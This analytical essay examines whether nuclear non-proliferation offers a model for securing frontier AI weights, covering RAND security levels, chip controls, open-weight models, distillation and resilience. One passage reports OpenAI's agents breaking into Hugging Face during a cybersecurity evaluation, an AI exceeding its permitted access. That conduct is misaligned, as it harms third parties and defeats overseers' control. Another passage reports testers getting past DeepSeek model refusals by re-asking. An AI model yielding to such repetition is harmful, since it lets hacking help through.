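OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or just below it, according to security assessments reported by the Financial Times on 4 December 2026. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well short of what they would need against China (Financial Times, quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

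Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But the company had already acknowledged in an August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using the most advanced techniques, and that no other leading developer's safeguards did either. So the dispute is about how close Anthropic is to SL3, and neither side thinks the company could reliably keep out a determined major power.

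On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that he may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

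Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect on the technology as a whole looks much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates this. The company's other research continues during the pause.

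### How much security is enough?

Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to be able to stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who would leak weights out of conviction. They call security against superpowers "implausible", partly because it could take years of extreme effort. They say that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Forcing these researchers out would send their talent abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated. A rival might also see a sealed-off project as a bid for dominance and try to sabotage it.

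They also think it would be worse for the weights to be published than for a superpower to steal them. A government that steals weights can still be deterred from using them to cause a catastrophe, but once weights are published, any terrorist can get them and nobody can take them back.

Others want protection against states, up to SL5. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American companies had to withstand the full force of Chinese espionage, because a country that could copy the weights would wipe out America's lead overnight. He also argued that this lead would give developers time to make their systems safe. Amodei's case for slowing down depends on a similar assumption, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as America being far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That is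 much less true if China can steal the newest model.

What a thief could steal is also becoming more valuable. Faisal reports that the National Security Agency warned on 2 December that AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that threatened widely used encryption. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more on security and "should frankly be required to". Rosen accepts that isolating systems and restricting what employees can see may slow development.

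Much of this disagreement arises because people fear different catastrophes. Someone who mainly fears a terrorist with a pathogen can accept a lower security standard than someone who fears a Chinese lead in AI. But the two dangers overlap, because if a state steals weights, a terrorist or disgruntled official could then take them from that state, just as a new nuclear state adds another stock of uranium to guard. SL3 would be enough against terrorists only if every state able to defeat it also kept the stolen weights secure.

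For now, the choice between the two standards makes little practical difference. Hendrycks and colleagues include protection against insiders in their lower standard, and Anthropic says it cannot yet stop sophisticated insiders, so supporters of either standard would want it to fix that first.

### The three no's applied to AI

Allison's three no's can serve as a rough checklist for AI. The version below is an illustration. Neither Allison nor Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed it as a programme, although people advocate parts of it.

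"No loose nukes" would become "no stolen weights and no smuggled chips". This is the closest match, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose nearly all of it. The Chip Security Act would provide part of the chip tracking. AI does not yet have an equivalent of Allison's "gold standard", under which America and Russia would have tested each other's defences. RAND's scale could provide the standard, but American and Chinese developers would be very unlikely to let each other's governments test their defences by trying to break in.

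For AI, "no new nascent nukes" would mean no new uncontrolled capacity to make or amass chips. Like enrichment plants, chip factories and large data centres are expensive, slow to build and easy to see, so other governments have time to object. Hendrycks and colleagues want controls on the components used to manufacture chips, and the United States already restricts sales of chip-making equipment to China. Amodei supports the MATCH Act, which would press allied countries to adopt similar restrictions. He also supports the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Chip Security Act.

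These measures fall short of Allison's rule, which would have applied to every country that did not already make fissile material. The chip rules single out China and a few other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to build more chip factories so that it depends less on Taiwan. They aim to control who gets the chips, but they set no limit on the world's total supply.

Allison's rule of "no new nuclear weapons states" would become "no new frontier developers", meaning that no more companies or countries could gain the ability to train the most advanced models. Neither Amodei nor Hendrycks and colleagues propose this. Hendrycks and colleagues advise superpowers against trying to be the only state with capable AI, and they prefer legal liability to licences as a way of making developers improve their safeguards. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous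 models, whether they come from his own company or a newcomer. Lifland goes further and calls for a pause in AI research, followed by an international agreement to slow down. That would restrain existing developers too, whereas Allison's rule let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons.

A freeze on new developers would also be hard to defend because it would protect a handful of companies from competition and leave most governments permanently dependent on foreign models. Allison admitted that countries without nuclear weapons had little reason to like his nuclear version. The Non-Proliferation Treaty at least promised them access to civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb. A freeze on AI developers would need a comparable offer, such as guaranteed use of the finished models.

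## Where does the comparison with nuclear material break down?

Guarding uranium works because terrorists cannot make their own and a thief gets only what he carries off. AI differs on both counts, and in other ways too. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. She accepts that the differences are large, but argues that it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

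### Copied weights cannot be recalled

Stolen uranium is missing from the store, so its owner may notice the theft, and the danger is over if the police find it. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place. He can make as many further copies as he likes, and nobody can ever be sure that all of them have been deleted.

The comparison breaks down mainly over how much damage one theft can do. All the highly enriched uranium known to have been trafficked is well short of the amount needed for one bomb, so nuclear security could fail to stop small thefts and still prevent a bomb. One stolen copy of a model's weights could supply every terrorist group that has the chips to run it. Detection is a smaller difference, since owners of stolen nuclear material have seldom noticed the loss either.

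An example with invented numbers shows how demanding this is. Suppose five developers hold dangerous weights, and each independently has a 2% chance of a leak every year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If every developer cut its yearly risk to 0.2%, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or just under 10%. But if one of the five stayed at 2%, the chance would be about 25%, more than double what it would be if all five had improved.

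The same spies would try the same methods on every company, so leaks would tend to cluster rather than occur independently. This makes the chance of at least one leak somewhat lower than the formula gives.

A theft also does not necessarily make the weights available to everyone, since a state that steals them has good reason to keep them to itself. Models also become outdated, while uranium, for practical purposes, does not. HEU stolen in 1992 would still work in a bomb, whereas the best model of 2024 is now weaker than models anyone can download. This is somewhat reassuring for a government worried about losing its lead, but less so for one worried about pathogens, because a model that can guide a novice through making one will still be able to do so years later.

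### The same capability keeps getting cheaper

Terrorists can neither enrich uranium nor train a leading AI model, but other companies can train comparable models, and they need less compute to do so each year. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 chips to train would take 1,250 two years later, after three halvings, and about 160 after four years, even if the chips did not improve.

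Ackerman and Potter feared that laser enrichment might one day do something like this for uranium, but in AI, costs have routinely fallen. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, built a thought experiment on this contrast in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, her 2025 reply to Hendrycks and colleagues. She imagines that a bomb needs less uranium each year, and at lower enrichment. At first, governments could watch just the big enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

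Toner concludes that the usefulness of chip controls depends heavily on what a policy is trying to restrict. They are a realistic way to limit who can build the very best models, because those models need enormous clusters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models grows roughly fivefold a year. But stopping terrorists means restricting a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. Once someone has built a model with that capability, building another costs less. Chip controls won't stop anyone from assembling eight chips in a basement, which may eventually be enough to build such a model.

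This seems right, and it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep a dangerous capability from terrorists indefinitely. But delay still has some value. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. She wants to lengthen it with limited restrictions and use it for measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and training power grid operators.

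How much a delay helps depends on what defenders need to do in that time. Software companies can fix many flaws in six months. Building the capacity to produce a new vaccine quickly probably takes years, so a short delay may help much more against hackers than against pathogens.

### Know-how is harder to guard than weights

Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. The knowledge they stole saved time, but the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium before it could test a bomb in 1949. In AI, knowledge can also reduce the amount of hardware needed, because a better training method does the same work with fewer chips.

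Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Their study extends RAND's earlier work on model weights and is based on a literature review, as well as a workshop and follow-up discussions with twenty experts. Its findings are therefore informed judgements, not measurements of how often thefts succeed.

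A company can keep weights on a few well-guarded servers, but an insight may exist in code, in a slide for executives and in the heads of dozens of employees at the same time. The most valuable insights are not necessarily the hardest to steal. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, rests on an idea so compact that workshop participants thought something like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The study lists 44 ways to obtain insights. The experts considered those involving people, such as exploiting a talkative employee, highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

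The study sets out five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights.

| Insight security level | What it involves |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic security and good industry practice, which many leading developers may already follow |
| 3 | Formal classification of information, programmes against insider threats, separated networks and checks on suppliers |
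| 4 and 5 | Isolated and shielded workplaces, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication |

The central principle is compartmentalization, which becomes stricter from level 2 upwards. A company divides its information so that fewer machines hold each insight and fewer people know the whole of it. Stricter compartmentalization slows research, because researchers make progress partly by talking to each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two levels to reshape how a company works more than equivalent protection for weights would, and think some of the measures may need government help. They take no position on which insights companies should keep secret.

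The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how much good insights can reduce the resources needed to build a competitive model. Its V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American ones on several tests, reportedly with a tenth or less of the compute and budget. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because its published figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

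That last figure also points to the best reply, which is that terrorists gain much less from stealing a training recipe than a rival company does, because a recipe is useless to a group with no chips, data or engineers. The exception is methods for improving a model after its main training. Many of these are cheap, and a small team could use them to make a downloaded model more capable.

### Capabilities also spread without theft

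Several companies publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, while no state with a uranium stockpile does anything comparable. Terrorists may therefore not need to steal a model.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from about four to ten months. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In October the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months, using a newer open model and its own tests (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). For capabilities in general, Edwards and Emberson (2026) put the average lag in early 2026 at four months in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*.

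The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune their models to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. On any of these figures, perfect security at the leading American companies would keep a capability out of general circulation for less than a year, as long as other companies keep catching up and releasing open models.

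Publishing a model's weights also removes most safeguards. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A company that runs its own model can ban a user or withdraw the model, but it cannot do either once people have their own copies.

Open-weight models still have limits. In a simulated attack on a company network, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through. AISI also found benefits in openness, such as letting hospitals or companies run a model without sending their data to anyone. A developer or a government can decide against publishing a model that proves dangerous, but the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, which puts them beyond the reach of American law.

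A second route is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, whose weights never leave their servers. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese companies of doing this "at an industrial scale" to American models since at least late 2024. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026)). They alleged that the companies broke the American developers' terms of use, sent requests by several routes to gain access, and shared premium subscriptions among teams, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026)).

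China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry's point about the technique is fair, but it does not address the charge that these companies broke the rules to gain access.

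Distillation itself is of little use to a terrorist group, which would need a great many outputs and then a computing cluster to train on them. The danger is that a company will distil a strong model and publish the resulting weights. DeepSeek and Z.ai both publish weights, though nobody outside the two companies knows how much of their models' ability came from distillation. American developers can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are and watching for suspicious patterns of requests. These measures control how a model is used, and securing its weights more tightly would not strengthen them.

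### Uranium can stay in a vault

Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so governments could remove it from dozens of countries with little loss to anyone. Developers earn money from model weights only while the weights run on servers that answer millions of requests, so a developer that locked them away completely would have no product.

AI also lacks the fairly clear separation between civil and military programmes that exists in nuclear technology (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). An inspector who finds weapons-grade uranium has reason for alarm, but a large cluster of chips could be in use for designing drugs or planning cyberattacks. Most countries also decided that the drawbacks of a bomb outweighed its benefits, as Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out, and almost all of them kept to that decision. Few will decide the same about AI, which is expected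 to bring growth across the whole economy.

Some harms require no theft. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI still had the agents' weights, so guarding them from outsiders could not have prevented the break-in.

The constant use of model weights has one advantage for security. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers can see what people ask, refuse requests and cut off users. Nobody who hands over uranium keeps that kind of control. Someone who steals the weights escapes all of these checks, which is a reason to guard them, but developers also need to monitor use well.

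### Resilience instead of denial

The best-known alternative comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They urge governments to reject non-proliferation and invest in resilience, society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes. They think non-proliferation is infeasible because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of training one is insignificant to a state or a rich company. As that cost falls, enforcement would have to become more draconian.

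They also call the strategy of keeping AI scarce brittle, because a government that relies on it may neglect its other defences and then have nothing to fall back on when weights leak. Concentrating AI in a few companies adds another weakness, because a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it, much as worms once spread through the world's many Windows machines.

Resilience means defending the places where an attack would do damage. Against hackers, that includes using AI to help find and fix flaws in the software of hospitals, schools and power grids. Against bioterrorists, it means controlling dangerous materials and equipment, which works whether the attacker learned his methods from a chatbot or a library. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) made a similar case a year earlier, but presented adaptation as a complement to restricting AI's capabilities,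 not a substitute.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that weights and chips can be treated like uranium, but the biological part of their programme is closer to Allison's approach than it first appears. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA is guarding a scarce physical ingredient of a pathogen before a terrorist can get it.

In their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access may help in the short run. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, and conclude that governments should use those months to build resilience. They also admit that the American government has done little of this work, which needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies.

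That admission is important because, if governments are bad at building resilience, the alternative defences won't be ready, and a few extra months of denial may be worth more than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. Attackers can also move quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 for each browser release. Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used one to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, but also quotes the objection that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

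Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, propose modeling AI governance on standard-setting bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get without them. Advanced chips come closest to meeting that condition, since one Taiwanese company makes most of them with machines from one Dutch supplier. But Horowitz and Kahn expect competitors to catch up, and say export controls can only delay this.

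They also argue that a nuclear weapon changes a state's position as soon as the state has one, while AI's value rises gradually with its quality. This is true of states competing for power. But a terrorist may care only whether a model is good enough to get him through the steps he cannot manage alone, and that is much more like the difference between having a bomb and not having one. Product safety standards would do little to stop him unless they also limited which models companies could publish.

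### Allison's own view, and the defenders' reply

Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, say that AI differs from nuclear weapons at least as much as it resembles them, and Allison does not simply apply his nuclear programme to AI. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of the bomb. AI is also spreading too fast for arms control that takes decades to negotiate. Nuclear weapons were physical objects that inspectors could count, but "the essence of artificial intelligence is conceptual".

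The last point is a large concession to the critics, since Allison's case for locking up uranium depended on its being finite and countable. Kissinger and Allison draw mainly diplomatic lessons from the nuclear age. Washington and Moscow each feared that terrorists might steal a weapon from the other, so they discussed how to prevent it even while they competed. The article calls for a similar conversation between the American and Chinese presidents, an advisory group of scientists from both countries and, eventually, an international agency like the IAEA. It does not propose a gold standard for guarding weights or an inventory of the world's chips.

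Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the same shared interest, which lets them answer some of the criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor object that states can easily afford to train their own models, but Hendrycks's non-proliferation proposals are aimed at terrorists and small rogue states. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that they were not meant to restrict other superpowers, which "seems harder". The charge of brittleness also applies only in part, because Hendrycks and colleagues combine controls on chips and weights with safeguards on the models people use.

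Toner's objection is harder to answer because it also concerns terrorists. Falling costs and published weights will give them today's capabilities even if the superpowers guard everything they own. The defenders' best hope is that China comes to see dangerous open-weight models as a threat to itself, since a pathogen made with a Chinese model could kill people in China as easily as anywhere else. But Chinese developers are winning users abroad with cheap models, and a ban on publishing the best of them would hurt their business now to prevent a harm that may never happen.

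Toner suspects that many advocates of non-proliferation have more modest aims than they state in public. She thinks they want a delay of a year or two before anyone publishes a dangerous new capability, and better protection against Chinese theft. She supports such delays but disputes that governments could keep these capabilities away from terrorists permanently.
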